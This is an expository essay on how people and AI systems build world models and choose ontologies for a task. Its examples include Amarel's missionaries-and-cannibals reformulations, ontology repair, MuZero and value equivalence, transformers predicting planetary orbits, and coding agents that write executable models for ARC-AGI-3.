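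The third experiment was also less open-ended than it sounds, because the researchers chose only nine of the 81 details the commentators produced. They preferred details about one athlete and one event, and left out general conditions such as rain. The selected details introduce new variables, but these fit easily into a model of individual athletes.

### Choosing obstacles and adding variables

The mazes are a clear case of selection, because every construal in value-guided construal is a subset of the same obstacles. Ho and colleagues state that the simplified task has the same states, actions and goals as the full one, so a person who ignores an obstacle still divides the board into the same squares. The experiments could not have shown anyone grouping several obstacles into "the wall on the left", because the model has no such object and every question was about a single obstacle.

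The sports system has no such list, and its programs can include variables that aren't in the story. One biathlon story says only that results depend on skiing speed and shooting accuracy. The language model added an overall score for each team, gave the two parts equal weight, and assumed that stronger athletes would probably shoot better too. For another story, it set the effect of an energy drink at a 30% increase in an athlete's pull. The system builds each program as a new model for one story and doesn't keep it for the next.

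The system mostly formed new groupings of old features, though, and needed help with a new feature. Llama had learned about energy drinks and injuries during training, and the system's programs often stayed close to the examples in its prompt. It could rearrange the parts of those examples for a new sport but had trouble inventing new parts. At first it could not properly interpret a comment that an athlete was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4, because it had no way to represent the order of matches. After the researchers added an example with a function for the order of events, it could model what happened before, during and after an injury.

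People may well be better at this than the system. We can't tell from the sports experiments, because the participants already knew that an injury affects later matches but not earlier ones.

### Whether people build such programs

Matching people's answers doesn't show that people write anything like a program in their heads. Any method that weighs the evidence sensibly would give similar answers. The researchers' handwritten programs also came close to people's answers in the first two experiments, though no participant had seen those programs.

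Wong and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. They treat the system as a hypothesis about how minds work, but conclude from the data only that people's judgments are consistent with probabilistic reasoning over a small set of relevant variables. They don't claim to know why programs match people better than Llama alone does. It could be because a program forces the answers to agree with one another, or because it gives more weight to causes than to the wording of the story. They also found that the system's answers were smoother and less certain than people's, and varied less from one simulated participant to another.

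A later study, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), adds evidence that "mental programs" made of both ordinary language and code best explain how people infer rules and decide what to ask next. The same difficulty remains, because this finding also rests on how well a model fits people's behaviour. If mental programs do mix language and code, they may also be much looser than programs a computer can run.

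Wong and colleagues suggest looking at reaction times and systematic shifts in people's judgments, which could reveal more about the steps people go through. If people build a model for each story, they should probably take longer when they have to supply more of the model themselves. The times already recorded can't show whether they do. People took a median of 2.24 minutes to answer questions about a fully explained story and an average of 2.81 minutes for a briefly explained one, but a few slow people can raise an average much more than a median. Those given the full explanation had also studied the rules of each sport beforehand.

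## Changing the representation of a puzzle: missionaries and cannibals

A problem solver can sometimes save far more effort by changing what counts as a state than by leaving obstacles out of a maze. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), the computer scientist Saul Amarel reformulated an old river-crossing puzzle five times, and each change made it easier to solve.

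Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross from the left bank of a river to the right in a boat that holds two people and can't cross empty. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber, on either bank or in the boat. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. In the table, 310 means three missionaries, one cannibal and no boat on the left bank.

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards |
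|---|---|---|
| Start | | 331 |
| 1, to the right | Two cannibals | 310 |
| 2, to the left | One cannibal | 321 |
| 3, to the right | Two cannibals | 300 |
| 4, to the left | One cannibal | 311 |
| 5, to the right | Two missionaries | 110 |
| 6, to the left | One missionary, one cannibal | 221 |
| 7, to the right | Two missionaries | 020 |
| 8, to the left | One cannibal | 031 |
| 9, to the right | Two cannibals | 010 |
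| 10, to the left | One cannibal | 021 |
| 11, to the right | Two cannibals | 000 |

Amarel describes the sixth crossing as difficult for people, because two travellers have to go back to the bank that everyone is trying to leave. People tend to reject moves that look like a step backwards, but the only other safe move at that point is to undo the fifth crossing. A computer program that tries every safe move does not have this difficulty.

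### From names to counts

Amarel's first formal description names all six people and records whether each is on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat. With at most two aboard, there are 496 ways to place the people and two places for the boat, which makes 992 states.

The first simplification is to ignore loading and unloading. The puzzle has a safety rule for each bank and another for the boat, but Amarel proved that the boat's rule is redundant. Suppose there are N missionaries and N cannibals, with M missionaries and C cannibals on the left bank. The left bank is safe if M = 0 or M ≥ C. The right bank has N − M missionaries and N − C cannibals, so it is safe if M = N or M ≤ C. Both banks are therefore safe only if M = 0, M = N or M = C.

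Every safe crossing starts and ends in one of these three cases. If M stays at 0 or at N, the boat carries only cannibals. If M equals C both before and after, it carries equal numbers of each. A crossing from one case to another carries at least as many missionaries as cannibals. So cannibals never outnumber any missionaries in the boat, as long as the banks are safe before and after. A solver can therefore treat each crossing as a single action and describe only the moments between crossings. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, give 2⁷, or 128, states.

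The next step is to drop the names. The remaining rules depend only on the sizes of groups, so exchanging one missionary for another never changes which moves are allowed. The total numbers of missionaries and cannibals are also fixed, so the numbers on the left bank determine those on the right. Three numbers are therefore enough to describe a state. M and C count the missionaries and cannibals on the left bank, and B is 1 if the boat is there and 0 if it isn't. For N pairs there are 2(N + 1)² such states, or 32 for three pairs. The state 221, for example, covers nine arrangements of named people. *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) gives the same comparison of 128 states with 32, and adds that people seem to search even less than a program that uses the smaller description.

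### Time reversal and the grid

Reversing the order of the crossings in a solution and swapping the two banks gives another solution. Amarel defined the mirror image of each state (M, C, B) as (N − M, N − C, 1 − B). He proved that if a boatload takes the travellers from state s to state t, the same boatload takes them from the mirror image of t to the mirror image of s.

After five crossings, a solver reaches 110. The mirror image of that state, 221, must be five crossings from the goal, and the difficult sixth crossing connects the two. So the solver only has to search the first half of the schedule and can get the second by reflection. This halves the depth of the search, though the number of states is still 32.

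To look for further patterns, Amarel drew the counts as a grid, with M along one axis and C along the other. The boat's position no longer needs separate points, because the direction of each arrow shows where the boat has gone. For three pairs, the grid has 16 points, 10 of them safe. The proof about the boat's rule shows that every safe point has M = N, M = C or M = 0, and these three lines form a Z. The solution runs along the top line, jumps to the diagonal, then jumps to the bottom line and follows it to the goal.

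In Amarel's experience, people solved the puzzle much more easily when they saw it as finding a path on this grid, although he reported no experiment. The sixth crossing is easier to understand on the grid, where it is the only way to bring the boat back without moving from the diagonal to the top line.

The grid also helps show which versions of the puzzle have a solution. With a boat for k people, the jump to the diagonal and the return trip after it leave at least N − k + 1 of each group on the left. The next jump, to the bottom line, must take all of those missionaries across at once, so this route works only if k is at least (N + 1)/2. A boat for four or more can carry any number of pairs across, because the travellers can move steadily down the diagonal.

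### Macro-moves between the narrows

Moving along each line of the Z is easy because it follows a fixed routine of crossings. The critical points, which Amarel calls the "narrows", are where a path gets from one line to the next. He defined macro-moves, sequences of crossings that a solver can use as single steps between these points. For three pairs, one macro-move leads from 331 to 221 in six crossings, another from 221 to 020 in one, and a third from 020 to 000 in four.

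Each macro-move is in effect a small theorem that a routine works and that no shorter one does the same job. Once the solver knows this, it can ignore the states the routine passes through. That leaves the start, the goal, four fixed points and k − 1 other points on the bottom line, which is at most 5 + k states however many people have to cross.

In Amarel's larger example, nine missionaries and one cannibal on the left bank have to change places with eight cannibals on the right, using a boat that holds four. The solver only has to compare a few routes made of macro-moves. The best takes 15 crossings, and the others take 21 and 27.

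| States to distinguish | Three pairs, boat for two | Nine pairs, boat for four |
|---|---|---|
| Named people, including those in the boat | 992 | 179,044,352 |
| Named people, between crossings only | 128 | 524,288 |
| Counts on the left bank | 32 | 200 |
| Ends of macro-moves | At most 7 | At most 9 |

A count is a new grouping of old features, since anyone who can name the people on a bank can also count them. The narrows are further from the original story because they depend on how the safe states connect rather than on any property of a traveller. A researcher worked out these descriptions over many pages, so they show how much a solver can gain from a new ontology, but not whether ordinary solvers make one.

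### What a machine could do in 1968

Amarel made all the changes by hand, but he also considered which of them a program could make. He thought the theorem provers of the time could show that the boat's rule was redundant, and that programmers could fairly easily get a machine to look for redundant rules. Switching from names to counts also seemed feasible for a program, because the safety rules refer to group sizes. He thought a machine could prove the time-reversal symmetry once someone had suggested it, and he called a program that searched for symmetries "within sight".

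Amarel was less sure about the Z. A program could probably derive the three lines, but it would first have to find a theorem worth proving. The hardest part of building the smallest state space was finding the narrows. He thought a machine might conceivably find them if it had a good picture of the space, but very little was known about how it could choose that picture or the basic elements of the description. He didn't know whether the grid would help a program or worked only because of how people see and reason. Researchers have since trained systems that learn abstractions from experience. This avoids the need for a proof at each step, but it also loses the guarantee that a proof provides.

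### Elaboration tolerance

The smaller descriptions are hard to adapt when the puzzle changes. The AI researcher John McCarthy illustrates this in *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003) with about 20 variations on the puzzle. In one there is a bridge, in another the boat leaks, and in another the travellers have hats they can exchange. People can usually take in such a change from a single sentence. McCarthy calls this ability to accept a change to the facts without starting again "elaboration tolerance". He finds very little of it in the count description, largely because that description fixes the set of states in advance.

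In a version that the puzzle writer Henry Dudeney published in 1926, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. The solution in ProofWiki's *Henry Ernest Dudeney/Modern Puzzles/192* takes 13 crossings. The usual schedule fails at crossing 8, when a cannibal has to bring the boat back from the right bank. The only cannibal who can row had to bring it back at crossing 4 and has been on the left bank since.

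To fix this, the two rowers cross together after crossing 6, and the rowing missionary returns with a cannibal who can't row. That leaves the rowing cannibal on the right bank, ready for the later trip. But if we only count the travellers, the state goes from 221 to 110 and back to 221, so the two crossings seem to achieve nothing. Amarel's search procedure abandons any line that returns to an earlier state, so with the count description it would reject moves that solve the puzzle.

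The new fact undermines the argument for dropping the names, which was that exchanging one missionary for another makes no difference. But a solver doesn't have to bring back every name. It can track the rowing missionary, the other missionaries, the rowing cannibal, the other cannibals and the boat separately, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 states, still fewer than 128. The best description of the new puzzle is a different abstraction, which the solver can't get by adding a sentence to the old description.

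The flexible English description can hide consequences of a variation that are easy to see on the grid. In another variation, the boat holds three. McCarthy originally wrote that four pairs could then cross but not five, and corrected this in 2003 after Joohyung Lee showed that five could. The answer follows immediately from Amarel's condition, since (5 + 1)/2 is 3, and his paper includes an 11-crossing solution for that case.

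People seem to use both kinds of description. Someone solving the puzzle with counts can hear the sentence about rowing and start to tell the travellers apart, so they must still have access to the story and to what they know about boats. *Relations Between Representations of Problems* (McCarthy, 1970) had already distinguished the statements in which a problem naturally arises from the form convenient for searching, and tried to formalize the step between them. This division fits the version of the construction view in which people build a small model from a large store of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether that store has a single ontology.

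McCarthy wanted a logical language as tolerant as English is when combined with human background knowledge, and said he had not achieved it. In *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003) applied a programming method to this problem, in which a new class of object inherits the properties of an old one but can override some of them. They modelled 19 of McCarthy's variations without deleting or rewriting any of their general description of the puzzle. For the version with two rowers, they added separate groups for missionaries and cannibals who can row. Their system found plans for 17 of the variations, and the other two have no solution.

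This is a substantial answer to McCarthy, but Gustafsson and Kvarnström wrote every addition themselves. Of the simple changes, the hats required the most ingenuity, because the original model had only groups and the new one needed individuals. They added individuals while keeping the groups, and admitted that the result was more complicated than a model with individuals alone. Their method makes a description easier for a person to extend, but it doesn't enable a program to notice that its description needs extending.

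### Repairing an ontology after a failed plan

*Dynamic, Automatic, First-Order Ontology repair by Diagnosis of Failed Plan Execution* (McNeill and Bundy, 2007) describes a program that does notice, at least in some cases. The program, called the Ontology Repair System (ORS), helps a planning agent, which pursues a goal by requesting services from other programs. McNeill and Bundy consider one ontology for all such programs an impossible ideal, because people keep revising even an agreed standard and adapting it to local needs.

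In ORS, an ontology has a signature and a theory. The signature is the vocabulary, including the relations and the number and types of things each one connects. The theory contains the facts and the rules for actions, written in that vocabulary, so it is closer to a world model. ORS can repair both, but McNeill and Bundy were mainly interested in the signature.

In one example, a planning agent tries to submit a researcher's conference paper as a PostScript file. The publication agent asks whether the file is a PDF, learns that it isn't and rejects it. The planning agent's rule for submitting papers doesn't mention the format, so ORS infers from the question that the rule lacks a condition. ORS adds the condition, and the planning agent makes a new plan that converts the file first.

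The planning agent submits the paper successfully, but registration fails. The agent expected to be asked whether it had enough money, and in its ontology a statement about money contains an owner and an amount. The registration agent's question also contained "credit card". ORS adds a place for the method of payment to the definition of money and to every statement that uses it. The planning agent then plans again and completes the registration. Unlike the first repair, which changed a rule about submitting papers, this one changed what the agent could express.

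To choose a repair, ORS compares the last unexpected question before a refusal with the conditions the agent knew about:

- If the question uses a known relation with more or fewer items, ORS adds or removes a place for an item.
- If the number of items matches but one has an unexpected type, it changes the type.
- If the relation has a different name but the ontology links the two names, it substitutes the more general or more specific relation.
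- If nothing matches, it adds a new condition to the rule.

When the vocabulary matches and only a fact is wrong, ORS works back through the plan to find where the agent got the fact.

### The limits of repair

McNeill and Bundy first used seven test ontologies to confirm that ORS could make the repairs it was designed for. They then compared different versions of real ontologies and judged which changes ORS could have repaired if those changes had made a plan fail. ORS could have repaired 38.8% of all the changes. The share rose to 45.0% when they excluded changes to comments and formatting and changes they couldn't classify, and to 70.8% when they also excluded changes ruled out by ORS's restricted language or the planning setting. The 38.8% figure is the best guide to how ORS would cope with ordinary revisions, since people who revise an ontology don't avoid the changes ORS can't represent.

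ORS depends heavily on what other agents reveal. If an agent refuses a request without asking anything, ORS may work out that a condition is missing but not which one. It then marks the rule as incomplete and stops using it. It can also mistake an unfamiliar name for a new condition, and it can't diagnose several errors that interact. When it adds a place for an item, it often has to leave that place blank in older statements, which the planner then can't use. ORS also assumes that the other agents are honest and correct, and that their ontologies resemble its own.

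ORS would probably fail on the version of the puzzle with two rowers. It would have to change the states, actions and safety rules together to replace counts with separate groups, but it repairs one error at a time and assumes the errors are independent.

ORS can't make Amarel's simplifications either, but for a different reason. It can never discover that a condition like the boat's safety rule is unnecessary, because an unnecessary condition may make a plan longer but doesn't make it fail. ORS can sometimes remove detail from its vocabulary, but only when another agent uses a simpler form. Most new details also come from the other agent, so ORS acquires concepts that are new to it without inventing them. *On Repairing Reasoning Reversals via Representational Refinements* presents ORS as a first attempt at problem solvers that adapt their representations to both the problem and the environment,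 but ORS is much better at adapting to the environment.

ORS replaces the old ontology with the new one, so a repair lasts beyond the plan that prompted it. McNeill and Bundy doubted that this was always wise and suggested that an agent might keep earlier versions, since different ontologies could suit different situations and partners.

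## What learned world models keep and leave out: game planning, general agents and planetary orbits

Amarel simplified his puzzle by hand, but a neural network can learn a simplified description of a game through training. An influential early example is MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level and achieved the best results until then on a set of Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using the rules of each game, whereas MuZero learned its own model of what each move would lead to.

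### Predicting the score but not the screen

MuZero uses its model in three steps:

1. It converts what it observes, such as a picture of the screen, into a hidden state. This is a set of numbers without labels, unlike a world model written as code, whose variables at least have names.
2. For each move it considers, it computes the next hidden state and the reward the move will bring.
3. From each hidden state it predicts a policy, which here means how promising each possible move is, and a value, the total reward it can expect from there on.

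MuZero repeats the last two steps to look several moves ahead. During training, the program adjusts the network so that its predicted rewards match the rewards it receives, its values match the results of its games, and its policies match the moves its search selects. The network never has to predict the next picture. If the clouds behind a racing car have no effect on the score, the hidden state can omit them without making these predictions worse. In the paper's words, MuZero can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning as accurate as possible.

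The training task therefore shapes MuZero's ontology, but we can't infer from this how much the hidden states leave out. Training doesn't penalize a network for keeping track of the clouds if it has enough capacity to do so.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model can safely leave out. Their answer depends on a calculation called a Bellman update, which improves a guess about how good each state is. To update the guess for one state, a planner takes the reward it expects from its next action and adds the guessed value of the state that follows, reduced slightly because it lies in the future. If the action can lead to several states, the planner averages over them. Repeating this for every state brings the guesses closer and closer to the true values. In symbols,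 the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where π is the policy (the rule for choosing actions), v is the current guess, A is the action the policy chooses in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E stands for the average.

A model affects this calculation only through the rewards and next-state probabilities it predicts. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for chosen sets of policies and value functions if both models give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

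Suppose jumping in a video game lands the player on a ledge with a red flag half the time, on a ledge with a blue flag 30% of the time, and in a pit 20% of the time. The jump itself earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. If either ledge is worth 10 and the pit 0, the update is 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10) = 7.2. A model that puts the chance of the red flag at 80% and the chance of the blue flag at zero also gives 7.2. The model is wrong about the flags, but the error makes no difference to a planner that uses these values. A model with a single category, "ledge", would work equally well for that planner.

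If we add a value function for a task in which the red flag is worth 10 and the blue flag 4, the correct update is 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) = 5.58, but the mistaken model still gives 7.2. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both functions, so the planner now has to distinguish the flags.

Grimm and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Adding a policy or a value function can rule out models but never let new ones in, because each model must still meet all the earlier conditions. With enough policies and value functions, only the true model remains. They also proved that, when the rewards are known, the models that still qualify under m independent policies and k independent value functions can differ in at most S(SA − mk) numbers, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

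A complete model of a world with 10 states and 4 actions contains 360 free numbers. Four policies that between them try every action in every state, together with five value functions, leave at most 200 of these numbers undetermined. The same policies with ten value functions leave none. With only one policy, even ten value functions can leave as many as 300 undetermined, because that policy gives little information about actions it never takes.

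This works only if the functions are independent. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones rules out nothing new, so doubling the value of every ledge would not force the planner to distinguish the flags.

The true model is always value-equivalent, so an agent with unlimited capacity loses nothing by learning it. Leaving things out helps when capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They used three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better decisions, especially under the tightest limits on model size. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) attributes the difference to the usual methods, which fit a model without regard to its use and so may capture irrelevant parts of the environment.

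Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero works on this principle, and that it may perform better than similar programs because its training covers many policies and many functions. But they prove their results for models that share a given list of states, whereas MuZero learns its states along with its model. They leave open whether value equivalence would also favour particular ways of describing states. The result that many tasks leave only one model therefore applies when the list of states is already fixed.

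### Whether separate models are cheaper

Value equivalence might suggest that a system with many tasks should save effort by keeping a small model for each. Suppose a room has ten independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the lamp is on, and each of ten tasks depends on a different feature. A model for one task needs only 2 states, while a model that covers every possible condition of the room needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. To predict the effect of an action, a model also needs the probability of moving from each state to every other state, which makes the difference much larger.

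| Description of the room | States | Probabilities for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 2 in each | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| One flat model | 1,024 | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
| One factored model | Ten parts with 2 values each | 10 × 4 = 40 |

The flat model is a poor representative of the single-model view, however, because a single model can also consist of parts. A factored model has one small part for each feature and needs no more numbers than the ten separate models. A planner can also use it to answer questions that combine features, such as how likely the lamp is to be on while the window is open. When only the lamp matters, the planner can run just the lamp's part, as the selection view suggests.

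If the features affect one another, a shared model may even be smaller than a set of separate ones. Suppose ten features form a chain, and each feature's next value depends on its own present value and that of the feature before it. A model that predicts the tenth feature many steps ahead then needs a part for each of the ten features, a model for the ninth needs nine parts, and so on. Ten separate models need 55 parts in total, most of them duplicates, while one shared model needs only ten.

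Economy alone therefore gives no general reason to keep separate ontologies, but it can favour a new category that combines parts of the existing model. Suppose a task depends only on whether an odd number of the ten features are on, and every action switches exactly one feature. A model with two states, odd and even, is enough, but the factored model has to track all ten features to give the same answer. Like Amarel's counts, "odd" is a new grouping of old features, and a planner can't get it by ignoring some of them.

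### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, proving a theorem about what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. In their theorem, the agent receives a goal and observes the complete state of its environment. It can choose from at least two actions, whose effects don't change over time. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

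The goals can be sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. The theorem requires the agent to be reasonably good at all goals of up to n steps. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ = 0 means a perfect agent and δ = 0.5 means one that succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one. An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

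√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals. For the mover whose tilted sofa goes through the door nine times in ten, if δ is 0.5 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.06, so the estimate lies between 0.84 and 0.96. With goals about 100 times as long, the largest possible error falls to 0.006. A fairly unreliable agent must therefore still have learned accurate probabilities if it can handle very long goals.

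The observer extracts a probability by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the mover has to try the tilted sofa 50 times, bringing it back after each attempt. Before starting, the mover picks up a red strap, which means succeeding if the sofa goes through at most k times, or a blue one, which means succeeding if it goes through more than k times. A competent mover takes the blue strap when k is 20 and the red one when k is 49. The observer increases k step by step and notes where the choice changes. A perfect mover switches at 45, the median number of successes, and 45/50 gives the correct probability of 0.9. A less competent mover may switch a little earlier or later, and the error bound allows for this.

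Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. If the mover has a single try, they only need to know that tilting the sofa works better than pushing it straight. The exact probability doesn't affect the choice, so an observer can't recover it.

They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof needs only a small set of n suitable goals, so an observer can recover a model from an agent that isn't good at everything.

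This strongly supports part of the single-model view. An agent that can reach many distant goals must have information about how its environment works. Even if it uses a separate trick for each goal, those tricks together must contain the probabilities of the whole environment.

But the theorem doesn't show that the agent keeps this information in one place, or even that it uses it to plan. The observer decides in advance what counts as a state. In the sofa example, the observer records only whether the sofa went through. The recovered probability would be the same whether the mover thinks in terms of angles, the width of the hallway or a general sense of a tight fit. The goals also determine how much detail the observer can recover. If every goal concerns the number of chairs in the van, the mover's choices reveal how that number changes but not what happens to the antique chair.

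Requiring the agent to observe the complete state also excludes many practical cases. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables, such as the wiring the fire officer can't see.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used an example from the history of astronomy to test whether a network that makes very accurate predictions had also learned the law behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between each planet and the sun, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses don't address.

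The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star every week or every six months. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.

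To test for Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a new task and letting its weights change. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on others. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One contained only the planet's mass and another only the star's. When the researchers gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

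A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that sees only positions has little chance of learning that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force readings from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Because the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the network could have worked out their effect from those readings, leaving only the effect of distance to learn. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

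The five formulas show that the fine-tuned network did not apply one law of gravity, but they don't show that it contained five other laws. A formula search always returns something, and if the network's answers are mostly noise, the search will probably return a different formula for each sample.

The clearest evidence for a task-specific description comes from the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, then fine-tuned one to draw the whole board. The board it drew was often wrong in some squares but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In a separate test on five types of network, all five were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Grouping boards by their legal moves makes sense for a network that only has to produce a legal next move, but it leaves out information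 needed for other tasks, such as counting the pieces of each colour.

### Two replies from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that intervals 3,000 and 3,001 were adjacent.

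Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, fitted to estimate some quantity. The probes recovered the coordinates from the network's token representations with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, so the network would have had difficulty working out distances, and therefore forces.

They then trained networks on exact coordinates, adding small random errors to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to handle their own prediction errors. These networks predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens. The probe results depended on how many earlier positions each network received as input.

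| Earlier positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

From two positions, the network can work out the planet's speed and direction. To predict the planet's next position, it also needs the star's pull, so it has to compute something like Newton's force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. The ellipse gave more accurate predictions, because errors in a few positions matter less when there are many. Training a network only to predict orbits can therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's.

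These are different ontologies for the same planets. Kepler's includes a whole orbit, with a length and a width, while Newton's has a force that acts at each moment. Each network favored one description but also carried a fair amount of information about the other. The experiment was simpler than the original, because each system had one planet and the star's mass was always the same, so the force depended only on distance. A shorter memory might not be enough for a network to learn the law when the masses vary.

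Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network by fine-tuning it, because this changes the weights and may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the weights, and fitted a linear probe to estimate the force from the network's activations. On 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A probe that used the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had clearly done part of the calculation of the force.

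Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova, which all of them predicted badly. Linear probes for the gas's energy gave correlations of about 0.2 or less. Fine-tuning raised the figure to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict the energy during the test itself.

This is a persuasive case against concluding from the original experiment that the network had learned nothing about force, but a weaker case against concluding that it had learned no general law. The probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained 1/r² but also terms that don't belong in Newton's law. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning partly to narrow data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor results for our solar system, but in the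 larger test by Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten.

The two studies also measure different things. A probe shows that information about force is present in the activations, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. They point out that when researchers can read several descriptions from the same activations, a probe doesn't show which one the network uses.

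### When many tasks lead to one model

The orbit network was trained on an enormous amount of data but on only one kind of task, predicting positions. Another million solar systems would have made little difference, because a network can predict positions almost as well when it ignores a planet's mass. The Othello networks were likewise trained on millions of games, but only to predict the next move. The agents in the theorem by Richens and colleagues face many different goals in one environment, which gives them a much stronger reason to learn how the whole environment works.

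The number of tasks alone doesn't show how much they constrain a model, though. The result about independent value functions suggests that ten tasks that reward the same things constrain a model no more than one does. Tasks push a learner towards one shared model when they require different distinctions but depend on the same causes, like the features in the chain, because separate models would repeat much of the same work. Long tasks also favour a shared model, since they require accurate probabilities and not just a ranking of actions. If the tasks depend on unrelated features, or each ends after a single step, a collection of partial models can do just as well. It may do better if the learner is too small to hold a complete model.

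The order of training may matter too. Fine-tuning teaches tasks one after another, and in the replication by Internò and colleagues, learning the new task damaged what the network had learned from the old one. Training a network on positions and forces together might have produced a description that worked for both tasks, but none of these orbit experiments tried it.

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, criticizes researchers for training a separate model for each task. She argues that there are many tasks but only one world, with one set of physical laws. This is a good reason to expect that tasks overlap and that a shared model would therefore be useful. It doesn't show that one set of categories is best for every task, since Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces describe the same world. Zhu, who also wants agents to reuse what they learn,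 accepts that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction.

Even an agent with enough goals to determine every probability in its environment could store that knowledge in terms of forces, ellipses or quantities that no physicist has named. Wide competence is therefore good evidence that a system contains the information an observer is looking for, but it is little help in working out what form that information takes.

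## Agents that write a new world model for each game: ARC-AGI-3

Unlike MuZero, several AI agents now write their world models as computer programs, which makes the form of the models much easier to study. They use these programs to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to test how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations.

Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses from a few actions. The player gets no list of objects, no rule sheet and no stated goal, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player has to work out what the coloured cells represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually add rules.

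The official score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A player therefore loses points for trying things out in the game but not for thinking.

This makes ARC-AGI-3 a fairly direct test of forming an ontology for a new task. Players have to decide what the things in a game are, whereas people in the maze experiments could see which things were obstacles and only had to decide which ones to keep in mind.

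### Writing, checking and simplifying a model

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent based on Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a language model write and run code. The agent starts each game with the same instructions and a set of nearly empty program files. It then works through a cycle:

1. It writes code that turns the first picture of a level into a state, such as a list of objects and their positions.
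2. It writes a transition function, which predicts the result of each action. It also writes a check for whether the player has reached the goal.
3. It writes code that draws the picture each state should produce. A checking program replays all the recorded moves in the model and compares the results with the real pictures.
4. It simplifies the model by replacing special cases with general rules, then checks it again.
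5. It writes a planner, which searches the model for a sequence of actions that wins the level.
6. It carries out the plan through a "plan executor", which compares each new picture with the model's prediction and stops at the first difference. The agent then revises the model.

The agent has a simplifying step because many different programs can reproduce a few recorded moves. Rodionov borrows from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the rules and the data. The agent doesn't calculate this length but only receives repeated instructions to simplify its program.

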